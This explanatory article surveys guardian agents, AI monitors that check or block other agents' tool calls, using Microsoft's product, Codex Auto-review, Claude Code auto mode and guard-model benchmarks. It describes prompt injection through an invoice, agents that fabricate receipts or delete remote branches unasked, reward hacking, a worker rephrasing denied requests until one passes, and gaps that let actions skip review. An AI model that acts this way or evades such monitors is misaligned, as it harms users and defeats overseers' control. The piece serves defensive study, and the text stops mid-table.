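# Guardian agents: AI monitors with narrow scope and limited permissions

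## What guardian agents are and what is claimed for them

A guardian agent is an AI system that checks, reports on or blocks what another AI agent does. The worker is the agent it watches, which does the user's task.

Suppose a company uses a worker agent to read and approve expense claims. The worker opens an invoice from outside the company containing an instruction to email the staff's bank details to an unfamiliar address. It drafts the email, but before the email goes out, a guardian compares it with the worker's assigned task, finds no connection to expenses, and blocks it.

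The case adapts a hypothetical example that Microsoft gave in October 2026, when it announced a product called Guardian Agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* recounts the original example, in which an expense agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system could then withdraw the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. If the risk kept rising, the system could isolate or stop the agent.

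### Agents and the ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness passes it instructions, reads its output and carries out the requests in that output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides an agent into similar layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness, and the tools. A tool is any function the harness can run for the model, such as searching a mailbox or paying an invoice. The model requests a tool with a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and inputs, such as `approve_claim(id=4471, amount=312.50)`.

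Nothing outside the model changes until the harness runs the tool call. The harness then returns the result to the model as more text, and the model writes its next step. To prevent an action, a guardian must intervene after the model requests the call and before the harness runs it. Once the call has run, the guardian can only report it or limit what the worker does next.

Workers fail in several ways, and what a guardian has to look at depends on the kind of failure. A hallucination is output stated as fact that the source material or the world does not support. For example, the expense agent writes that a receipt covers dinner for four when the receipt gives no number of guests. Misuse occurs when a user, or an outsider who has gained influence over the agent, uses its abilities for a harmful end. An employee misuses the expense agent by getting it to split one large claim into five small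 ones, each under the approval limit.

Prompt injection gives outsiders that kind of influence. It is text in a document, web page or message that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction, like the line in the invoice. It works because the model receives both the owner's instructions and the invoice's contents as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

An overeager action is a harmful or unauthorised step that a worker takes to finish its task, without any attacker being involved. For example, the expense agent cannot approve a claim without a receipt, so it generates one. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* describes agents with legitimate credentials that improvise when blocked, citing as an example the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception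 to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, attributes such behaviour to training. She argues that developers train models to achieve results, which often leads to reward hacking (meeting the measure of success while missing its purpose), and that nobody has optimised the models around an organisation's norms.

All of these can end in the same tool call. A payment might go to the wrong account because of an invented account number, a dishonest user, an injected instruction or an overeager shortcut. To catch an invented number, a guardian needs the source document. To catch a dishonest user, it needs the company's rules and some knowledge of who is asking. To catch an injection, it needs to know where the instruction came from, and to catch an overeager shortcut, it needs to know what the user authorised. A guardian that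 does well on one of these may be close to useless on another.

### Counting a guardian's errors

A guardian's miss rate is the share of harmful or wrong items it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items it flags or blocks. The table shows a hypothetical guardian judging 100 actions, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Guardian blocks | Guardian allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
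| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The miss rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and the false alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Neither figure means much alone, since a guardian can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false alarm rate of zero by blocking nothing. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the guardian in the table is right 89 times out of 100, while one that allowed every action would be right 90 times.

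The problem is harder when harmful actions are rare. If the two rates stay the same but only one action in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 10,000 actions the guardian catches 8 of the 10 harmful ones and blocks 999 acceptable ones, or about 125 false alarms for every real catch. Most of what an ordinary office agent does is presumably harmless, so a guardian with a false alarm rate that looks modest in a test can be intolerable at work.

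### Gartner's definition

The term "guardian agent" comes from Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, according to IT Brew. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines it briefly as "AI designed to monitor other AI". Gartner (2025) gives a longer definition, describing guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI. They may be assistants that help people review and monitor content, or partly or fully autonomous agents that make plans, carry them out, and redirect or block actions.

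Gartner sorts guardians into three types by use. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use, so a reviewer would compare the expense agent's summary with the receipt. Monitors track what agents do and leave the follow-up to a human or another AI, so a monitor would log the unusual email and raise an alert. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the worker is running, and only a protector would stop the email. A reviewer or monitor needs only read access and a way to send alerts, but a protector needs some control over the worker.

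The firm also expects guardians to mature in three phases, which run roughly parallel to the types:

- Quality control: guardians ensure that AI systems produce the expected output at the expected level of accuracy.
- Observation: guardians help explain the AI they oversee, check that it does what its designers meant it to do, and provide a first defence against unexpected output.
- Protection: guardians detect rogue AI and shut it down before harm occurs.

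Some of Gartner's examples of guardian agents fall outside its own definition because they don't monitor an AI. One is a bank's agent that finds the best loan for a customer, and another is a parent's agent that checks whether a newly licensed teenager has arrived safely. The useful meaning is the narrower one, an AI system that reviews, tracks or blocks another AI agent.

The definition does not require a guardian to be small. Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst most associated with the idea, describes guardians that use a wide variety of AI capabilities and oversee "the full range of agent capabilities". They also use deterministic checks, which are rules run by ordinary code that always give the same answer for the same input.

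The analyst firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that guardian technologies would account for at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets by 2030. According to IT Brew, Gartner now estimates that guardians make up under 1% of what businesses spend on agentic AI and expects that share to reach 5–7% by 2028. IT Brew also reports Gartner's prediction that by 2029, guardians will eliminate the need for about half of the existing systems that protect agent activity at more than 70% of companies.

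### Why people proposed them

The main reason is volume. Litan argues that systems of many agents communicate too fast for human overseers to keep up with the errors and malicious activity. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 1,000 agents each make 200 tool calls a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each call. One reviewer could judge 960 calls in an eight-hour day, so the company would need more than 200 full-time reviewers.

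When Gartner first made this case, it was mostly about the future. In its May 2025 poll of 147 chief information officers and IT leaders, 24% had deployed fewer than a dozen agents and only 4% had deployed more. The number of agents has since grown a great deal. Microsoft (2026) counts more than 50 million that organisations registered in Agent 365, its system for managing agents, between May and November 2026. This is the vendor's own count, and a registered agent may do very little. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), a Japanese report on the Microsoft launch, says that when a company has thousands to hundreds of thousands of agents at work, its security staff can hardly check every alert.

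Human review has another weakness besides being slow. Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, discussed in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk" because the system that an attacker is targeting often decides whether to call in a human. A worker agent influenced by an injected instruction may never request a review.

These points make a good case for automatic checking but a weaker one for checking by AI. A sandbox, which is a technical boundary around the files, programs and networks an agent can reach, also runs at machine speed, and so does a fixed rule that no expense agent may send email. People can also make only the few decisions with serious consequences themselves. An AI guardian is useful where a fixed rule cannot make the necessary distinction, for example between an unusual but legitimate email to a supplier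 and a leak. Its miss rate and false alarm rate show how well it makes that distinction, and the volume argument does not address either rate.

### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

On 19 October, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced Microsoft's new measures for containing agent risk. Guardian Agents extend Project Perception, a security system Microsoft introduced in July. *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2026) describes that system as teams of agents, in which red agents simulate attacks, blue agents detect and sort threats, and green agents fix what the others find. Microsoft made the wider system generally available on 17 November under the name Microsoft Perception (Microsoft, 2026). Other developers have built guardians too, including the AI reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents.

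The October design has several parts, and only some of them rely on AI judgement. Each worker gets its own identity, separate from the person using it. Dynamic Permissions grants the worker only the authority that an approved task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Dynamic Agent Risk continuously assesses risk using signals from identity systems, data, devices, networks and the worker's own activity. It also looks for signs that the worker is drifting from what its user or organisation intended. As the risk changes, Dynamic Conditional Access tightens the limits. It can block writing while still allowing reading, cut network connections, require a human's approval, or stop the worker.

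The Guardian Agents work alongside this machinery. According to Help Net Security, they help security teams understand why a risk changed, investigate the evidence, and recommend or apply containment. People keep control of objectives and consequential decisions. In the expense example, the AI judges that something has gone wrong, but much of the protection comes from ordinary access control, because once the worker loses permission to approve, it cannot approve anything, however persuasive the injected text.

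Microsoft's guardians also have a broad scope. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* quotes the company as saying that their job is to "watch and moderate every action of every agent, before it happens". A guardian could hardly have a wider scope, and one that applies containment itself also holds considerable power. Microsoft narrows the worker agent instead. The launch shows that a very large vendor thinks guardians are worth selling, but it offers little support for the idea that a guardian should have narrow scope and limited permissions.

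### Two arguments for a small guardian

Proponents of small guardians often argue that a monitor with a narrow job and few powers is safer than the agent it watches. This claim combines two arguments, either of which could be true without the other.

One argument is about scope, the range of subjects, actions and questions that a guardian has to judge. A guardian that decides only whether a claim matches its receipt faces fewer kinds of case than one that decides whether an agent is behaving acceptably. Its developers can give it exactly the evidence it needs and test it on a large sample of the cases it will meet, so it should be wrong less often. This argument applies only to the questions the guardian is given. A receipt checker that makes no errors still does nothing about the email full of bank details, which would count as a miss if the checker were measured against everything the worker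 does.

The other argument is about permissions, meaning what a system is technically able to read, change, run or send, whatever its instructions say. It applies the long-standing security principle of least privilege to the guardian, giving it only the permissions its task needs. A guardian that can only read one queue of claims and answer "allow" or "block" cannot itself email anyone, even if an attacker gains complete control of its output. It should therefore do less harm when it makes an error or an attacker takes it over. Restricting its permissions does not change its error rate, however, and does not limit the damage when it wrongly allows an action, because that damage depends on what the worker can do.

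A guardian's scope and permissions can vary independently. One guardian might read every action in a company but only be able to raise an alert, while another might check only payments but hold an administrator's credentials. Even if the first makes mistakes more often, a single mistake by the second can do more damage.

The claim that guardians reduce hallucination is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that the guardian itself hallucinates less than a general-purpose agent, which is the scope argument again, or that fewer of the worker's hallucinations reach the user. A guardian could be very reliable on its own narrow question and leave the worker's hallucinations untouched because it wasn't set up to look for them. A guardian can also make mistakes of its own and still reduce the hallucinations that reach the user. If the table above describes 100 statements by a worker, 10 of them hallucinated,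 and the guardian withholds whatever it flags, the user sees 83 statements, 2 of them hallucinated. The worker hallucinates as often as before, and the guardian makes 11 mistakes, 9 of which keep true statements from the user, but the share of false statements the user sees falls from 10% to about 2.4%.

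## How a guardian reviews an action

Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, already use a guardian to check tool calls before they run. Both agents read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They used to stop for permission before risky steps, and developers gave it almost automatically. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

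Both companies now let a model answer in the developer's place. Anthropic introduced its version on 24 March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review, in April, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Both products are still changing. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists further edits in November to OpenAI's reviewer, which is called Guardian in the code.

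An entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour is a good test case. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Git, the program that tracks the project's history, keeps some branches on the developer's machine (local branches) and others on a server the team shares (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The command might have looked like `git push origin --delete login-fix report-v1`, where `origin` is the server and the last two words are hypothetical branch names. The user may have meant only the local branches.

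### What triggers a review

Neither guardian sees everything the worker does. In Codex, the sandbox determines what the guardian sees. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the worker can edit files in the project folder but cannot reach the network, and it can read but not change the folder where git keeps its records. Deleting a remote branch requires network access, so the worker has to request approval to run the command outside the sandbox. Codex sends that request to the guardian instead of the developer. Deleting a local branch would need approval too, because it changes git's records.

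The other triggers in OpenAI's *Auto-review* include edits outside the permitted folders, calls to external tools that require approval, and visits to a new website. Anything the sandbox already permits goes ahead without review. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the guardian.

Claude Code can decide what to review without a sandbox. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it puts each action through a fixed order of checks. It first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval. It then approves read-only actions and edits in the working folder, with a few exceptions, such as changes to protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the guardian model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Listing the branches is read-only,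 so it would normally pass without review, while the deletion would go to the classifier.

The user's permission rules can let some destructive actions skip review. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends rules broad enough to let the worker run any code, such as one that allows every Python command. It keeps narrower rules, but Anthropic warns that these can still allow a command with a destructive argument to run without review by the classifier. For example, `git push` can also delete remote branches, so if a developer has allowed every command beginning with `git push`, the worker could probably delete those branches without review. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but it adds delay.

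Codex has much the same gap. If the developer has turned on network access, the deletion may be able to run inside the sandbox without Auto-review checking it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had widened these boundaries by allowing all commands beginning with "python". A miss rate calculated only from the actions a guardian reviewed leaves out every harmful action that never reached it.

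### What the guardian sees

In the branch case, the two guardians would see different parts of the record.

| Part of the record | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request to clean up old branches | Shown | Shown |
| The worker's messages to the user | Shown | Withheld |
| The worker's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| The list of branches that git returned | Shown if relevant | Withheld |
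| The delete command | Shown | Shown |

Auto-review gets a shortened transcript and the exact request. OpenAI says Auto-review can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. In principle, it could look up when someone last changed each branch.

Anthropic withholds the worker's messages from the classifier so that the worker cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A worker about to delete a dozen branches may well have written that they are all stale and that the user implicitly approved. Anthropic withholds tool results because hostile text gets in through them. If a file contains a planted instruction, the worker reads it but the classifier does not. A separate probe scans tool results before the worker sees them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

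Anthropic tested other arrangements before choosing this one. When Anthropic also showed the classifier the worker's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the worker's framing less influence over the classifier. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This is weak evidence that a guardian can do better with less to read, because the set of real overeager actions that Anthropic describes has only 52 cases and the post gives no scores for the rejected arrangements.

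Without tool results, the classifier can detect that the user never named `login-fix`, but it can't check whether the branch is old, whether it belongs to a colleague, or whether the worker made the name up. The user's omission is enough to block the deletion in Anthropic's case, but it is less helpful when the branches are old and the user does want them deleted from the server.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts by having ordinary code collect them. The code now gives the classifier the repository's status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it can also report whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted. The status check wouldn't help in this case, because uncommitted work has nothing to do with remote branches. A company could fill the gap itself, since Anthropic lets a customer's program attach a note to a tool result for the classifier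 to read. The note might give the date of each branch's last change.

Anthropic's documentation describes these exclusions for reviews that Claude Code requests separately. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of answering the worker's own requests, and those reviews may use different inputs.

Auto-review can read the list of branches, so it may judge their age better, but reading the list also exposes it to text written by anyone with permission to create a branch.

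### How it reaches a verdict

Both companies write their policies in ordinary language, and customers can adapt them. OpenAI's policy covers data theft, searching for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. The reviewer weighs how risky an action is and how far the user authorised it. It denies critical-risk actions. It can allow a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no deny rule applies. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them. If the reviewer rated the branch deletion high-risk, it would have to decide whether "clean up old branches" was enough authorisation to delete these particular branches from the server.

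Anthropic separates hard blocks, which nothing the user says can lift, from soft blocks, which a listed exception or a specific request can lift. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a forced push, which can overwrite history on the server, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic says auto mode would also block the branch deletion, because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. If the user asked Claude to delete `login-fix` and `report-v1` from the server, the same command should pass.

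Delegation makes authorisation harder to judge. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, which takes its instructions from the main agent. If the main agent told a subagent to delete twelve named branches, the instruction would look like a clear request from a user, even if the user never asked for it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews each of the subagent's actions and, at the end, its work as a whole. The final review comes too late to block anything, so a flag then only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

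The verdicts also differ in how much they explain. Auto-review approves or denies and gives a written rationale, and the Codex app can show the risk level and the authorisation assessment beside it. In most sessions Claude Code reports only the name of the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". A fuller reason helps an honest worker find an acceptable route, but it also gives more useful information to a worker that is trying to get round the guardian.

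### A fast check before a slow one

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A guardian that reasons before answering may write hundreds of tokens about a harmless command. Anthropic's March design avoids most of that work by splitting the review in two.

The first stage answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. The two prompts are identical except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation on the transcript.

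Using two stages reduces the number of tokens the guardian has to output. On a sample of employees' tool calls, the first stage flagged 8.5% of acceptable actions. Suppose a reasoned verdict takes 300 tokens. Reasoning about 1,000 acceptable actions would then take 300,000 tokens. With two stages, the guardian would write 1,000 single-token answers and 85 reasoned verdicts, or about 26,500 tokens, less than a tenth as many. Most actions are also delayed only by the short answer.

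The order of the stages matters because a miss at the first stage is more serious than a false alarm. The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can correct a false alarm with a little extra time and computation, but it cannot catch a miss. This second review cuts false alarms (to 0.4% in the same sample) but inevitably releases some harmful actions as well.

Other monitors have made similar savings. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of a different set of safety classifiers, which check what its models write, from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one on the small share that the first check flagged. Codex's sandbox is in effect also a light first stage, but it runs on ordinary code. It has the same weakness, since whatever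 it lets through gets no review.

Auto mode may no longer work in exactly this way. Anthropic's November documentation describes a single classifier that runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than the one used in the March version.

### After the verdict

If the guardian approves the action, the harness runs the command and the worker continues. If the guardian denies it, the harness sends the denial back to the worker, which can then try something else. OpenAI adds an instruction telling the worker not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and to stop and ask the user unless it has a materially safer alternative. Claude Code gives a similar instruction. In the branch case, a sensible worker would list the candidate branches and ask the user which ones to delete.

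A denial therefore doesn't have to interrupt the user. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review judged 720 actions and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the worker found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Without the guardian, all 720 actions would have interrupted the user. False alarms are also tolerable, because a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one more attempt rather than ending the session.

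Some guardians refer certain actions to a person instead of answering the worker directly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a system that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had begun building before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. This brings human judgement to the hard cases, but the worker again has to wait for a person to reply.

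Sending denials to the worker is also risky, because the worker can keep changing a harmful request until a version gets through. If a guardian misses one harmful request in ten and its verdicts are independent, a worker that tries a different version each time has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one through in three attempts, and about a 65% chance in ten. Real verdicts are not independent, because a guardian will tend to repeat its judgement on similar requests, and this lowers the figures. The reasons it gives may raise them by helping the worker choose its next attempt.

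Both companies therefore limit repeated denials. Codex interrupts the worker's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews of that turn. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials, so a worker that mixes harmless requests with harmful ones will reach the limit of 10 first. Claude Code stops relying on the classifier after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and goes back to asking the user.

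Claude Code can also run with no user to ask, for example as a step in an automated build. In March, Anthropic said that such a run would end when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the worker keeps going, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This lets long jobs continue after a string of false alarms, but the limit no longer caps the number of attempts in unattended runs.

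Users can overrule a denial, within limits. In Codex, a developer can approve a single retry of the exact denied action. The retry goes through Auto-review again, and OpenAI notes that the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, a developer can mark a denied action for retry or state their intention plainly in the next message.

If the guardian gives no verdict because the request timed out or the answer was unreadable, Codex and Claude Code both block the action. Codex tells the worker that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, and Claude Code can end the turn after the server returns ten responses in a row without a verdict. Blocking by default means that a fault in the guardian can hold up legitimate work, but allowing actions by default would be worse, because anyone who could crash the guardian could bypass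 it.

### Reviewing the logs afterwards

A guardian can also read the record of what a worker has already done. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team uses an AI triage agent to do this with Codex. When security software on a computer raises an alert about something Codex did, the agent reads the Codex logs, including the user's original request, tool calls and their results, and approval decisions. Its analysis helps the security team tell expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation. In Gartner's terms, the triage agent is a monitor and Auto-review is a protector.

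The triage agent could not have saved the branches, but it could help the team quickly find out which ones were gone. The team could then restore any branch that a colleague still had a copy of. A data leak is harder to undo. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone noticed. Faster log review would have shortened the exposure, but preventing it would have required checking the agent's action beforehand.

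Log review has the advantage that it can cover actions inside the sandbox that never triggered a review, and it can take outcomes into account. It can also connect actions that look harmless individually, such as five expense claims that each fall just below the approval limit. But it depends on someone keeping the logs, and OpenAI leaves Codex's log export off by default.

Reviewing an action before it runs makes the worker wait. At a hypothetical two seconds per review, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would add 24 minutes across 10,000 actions, and reviewing all 10,000 would add more than five and a half hours. Log review adds no waiting, and a company can run it on a sample or only after an alert.

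Storing and processing the logs is expensive, though. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank using agents to sign up new clients, for example, would find it impractical to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They recommend recording less and concentrating on the riskiest uses, and point to network security, where teams may log one packet in a thousand. Sampling at that rate shows general patterns, but it would almost certainly miss a single command that deleted a dozen branches. People also have to review whatever the monitor flags.

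Reviewing actions beforehand also adds computing costs. OpenAI says that automatic reviews can add to a customer's Codex usage. Anthropic says its classifier adds a small number of tokens per tool call, and in August it stopped charging for them on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers may still pay, because Anthropic says separate classifier calls count towards their usage. Each of those calls sends part of the transcript along with the proposed action. Since file reads and most edits skip the classifier, most of the cost comes from shell commands and network operations, which include the branch deletion.

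## Narrow scope and the argument that it reduces error

Developers can narrow a guardian by giving it fewer subjects to cover, asking it one question per review, showing it less text, or limiting it to a fixed set of answers. Auto-review combines several of these methods. OpenAI describes it as having "a narrower job than the main agent", though its policy still covers many subjects.

Each kind of narrowing should reduce error for a different reason and fails under different conditions, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the others do. For example, a guardian might make fewer errors when it answers one question per review but more when it has less text to read.

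### Fewer subjects

When a guardian covers fewer subjects, developers can train and test it on a good sample of the cases it will handle, as they could with the receipt checker. They lose this advantage when the worker's actions differ from the cases they collected.

Existing guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often have this problem. Many were trained on chatbot conversations. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 existing models and one of their own on 7,369 recorded agent runs from six benchmarks (standard test sets). They scored each model from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that were unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the model flagged. In the table, "4B" means about four billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

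| Model | Main purpose | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Guarding chat | 28.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guarding chat | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | General use | 58.5 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Guarding agents | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General use | 84.2 |
| RePolicy-4B | Guarding agents | 88.2 |

The chat guards did worse than a small general model with no guard training. RePolicy-4B started from that same model and scored higher than much larger ones. The researchers were testing their own model, and one of the six benchmarks contains only unsafe runs, so that benchmark cannot measure false alarms. Without it, RePolicy-4B still averages 85.9, against 82.3 for GPT-5.4, the next best.

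*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports a similar gap in judging whether agents comply with policies. Its own 4B model reached 90.1% accuracy, while general safety guards mostly stayed below 60%. Judging by their scores, one version of Llama Guard seems to have flagged nearly everything and another almost nothing.

These results favour training a guardian for its specific job, which is not quite the same as giving it a narrow scope. RePolicy-4B, for example, specialises in one kind of record but judges agents that use many tools in many settings. Neither study directly tests whether narrow scope reduces error, which would require comparing two equally well-trained guardians, one covering few subjects and the other many.

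Specialised training can also prepare a guardian for the wrong task. AgentDoG was trained to judge agent behaviour. *StepGuard* (2026) found that one version was better than its underlying model at judging whole runs but worse at judging single steps, which a guardian must do to block tool calls. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains and found that their strengths varied by domain. Two Granite Guardian models, for example, consistently did well on human resources, finance and education. A good score on finance text is therefore weak evidence that a guardian can judge shell commands.

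### One question per review

A guardian that checks for one thing does not have to work out what to look for or apply thirty rules at once. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows how much this can matter even when the question is easy. In the test, an assistant presents a personal detail to a user as the user's own, and a monitor decides whether it belongs to another customer. In the easiest cases, the leaked detail is of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every one of these, while nine language models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

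Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested with both prompts, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The data are synthetic, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are much weaker than current ones. Still, the models evidently had much of the ability they needed but didn't use it until the prompt specified what to check.

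Real policies contain many rules, and some of them change what others mean. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies, which average 16, 29 and 33 rules. Models either read the whole policy and listed every broken rule, or judged one rule at a time. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which a model's list closely matched the correct one, averaged over four levels of strictness. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a guard model that accepts custom policies, and GPT-5.5 is a general model.

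| Kind of policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 56.8 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 64.5 |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 12.1 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Similar rules in invented terms | 2.1 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| Average | 23.6 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 |

The guard model's average score more than doubled when it checked one rule at a time. With the same change, GPT-5.5 did much better when rules had exceptions and worse when they were independent, and its overall score barely changed. The benefit of checking one rule at a time therefore seems to depend on how well the model already handles a long policy.

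The one-rule test also required a yes or no instead of a list, and it supplied the parts of the policy relevant to that rule. Supplying those parts probably matters a great deal. Suppose a company bans claims for alcohol except at client dinners. A guardian that sees only the ban will block a legitimate claim, so someone has to attach the exception first. Splitting a written policy into checks, some of which can become ordinary code, is a substantial job. It also multiplies the number of reviews, since a policy of 29 rules needs 29.

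RePolicy-4B avoids most of that drawback by selecting which policies to apply. It first reads a short description of each policy in a library, then opens at most five that seem relevant and judges the run against them. Jiang and colleagues varied the library from 10 policies to 50. The average F1 rose from 86.1 with 10 policies to 88.1 with 40, then levelled off, even though the guardian found the right policy slightly less often, with the rate falling from about 99.4% to 97.1%. A guardian can apparently have a large policy library without much harm if it reads only a few policies for each review.

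Another drawback of reading all the rules together is that their order can affect the verdict. When *LPG* (2026) shuffled the rules in a policy without changing their content, one 4B model's verdicts were consistent only about 80% of the time. A version that reasoned before answering was consistent 89% of the time.

### Less text to read

Irrelevant text can distract a guardian. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds documents found by a search to a model's input. The study gave five guard models 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged a chatbot's replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and in a hand-checked sample of 150 changes, 64% were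 for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the harm, and increasing the number to ten added little. For most of the guards judging replies, random passages did slightly less harm than passages related to the request. A developer who cuts a transcript from ten documents to three may therefore gain almost nothing, and text that looks relevant may be the most likely to mislead a guardian.

Xu also found that in sessions of 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models got worse as the session grew, by up to 39 percentage points, while the other five held steady or improved.

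Removing text has a cost that a better model cannot recover. Xu measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful records it blocks and the share of harmless records it approves, and shows that this has a ceiling:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½·D

D, the total variation distance, measures how much the records the monitor reads differ between harmless and harmful runs. It is 0 when both kinds of run produce each record equally often, and 1 when no record could come from both. Let A be the set of records the monitor approves, and let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the chances that a harmless run and a harmful run produce a record in A. Balanced accuracy is then ½ + ½·(P₀(A) − P₁(A)). By definition, D is the largest value P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any choice of A, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½·D.

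Deleting text can lower D but cannot raise it, so a shorter input can help only by bringing the guardian closer to its ceiling. Models often have plenty of room to improve this way, since those in Xu's easiest test scored 60.9% under a ceiling of 100%. But a guardian that cannot find out when anyone last changed `login-fix` gets the same input whether the branch is abandoned or in daily use. It can only guess which is true, so its ceiling on that question is 50%.

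*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a guardian that had too little information. The guardian monitored agents operating a computer, and when it saw only their low-level actions, it classified a covert file transfer as harmless. When it also saw the task and the worker's reasoning, it recognised the harm, although in rare cases the reasoning misled it. Anthropic found that the worker's messages made its classifier worse. The two findings do not really conflict, because a worker's words can either reveal its purpose or excuse a bad action.

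### One message or the whole history

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used *ORBIT*, a framework for testing the security of groups of agents, to compare a monitor that reads one message with a guardian that keeps the whole history. In the main coding test, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed problems in a shared codebase while an attacker controlled one and used it for sabotage.

Both reviewers ran on GPT-5 Nano, a small model. They gave each message or tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocked it if the score reached a threshold. The monitor read only the current item, while the guardian also read everything the same agent had produced earlier. The table shows results for 50 sessions with an attack and 50 harmless ones in each condition.

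| Threshold | Attack success, one message | Attack success, whole history | False alarms, one message | False alarms, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 72% | 72% | 0 | 0 |
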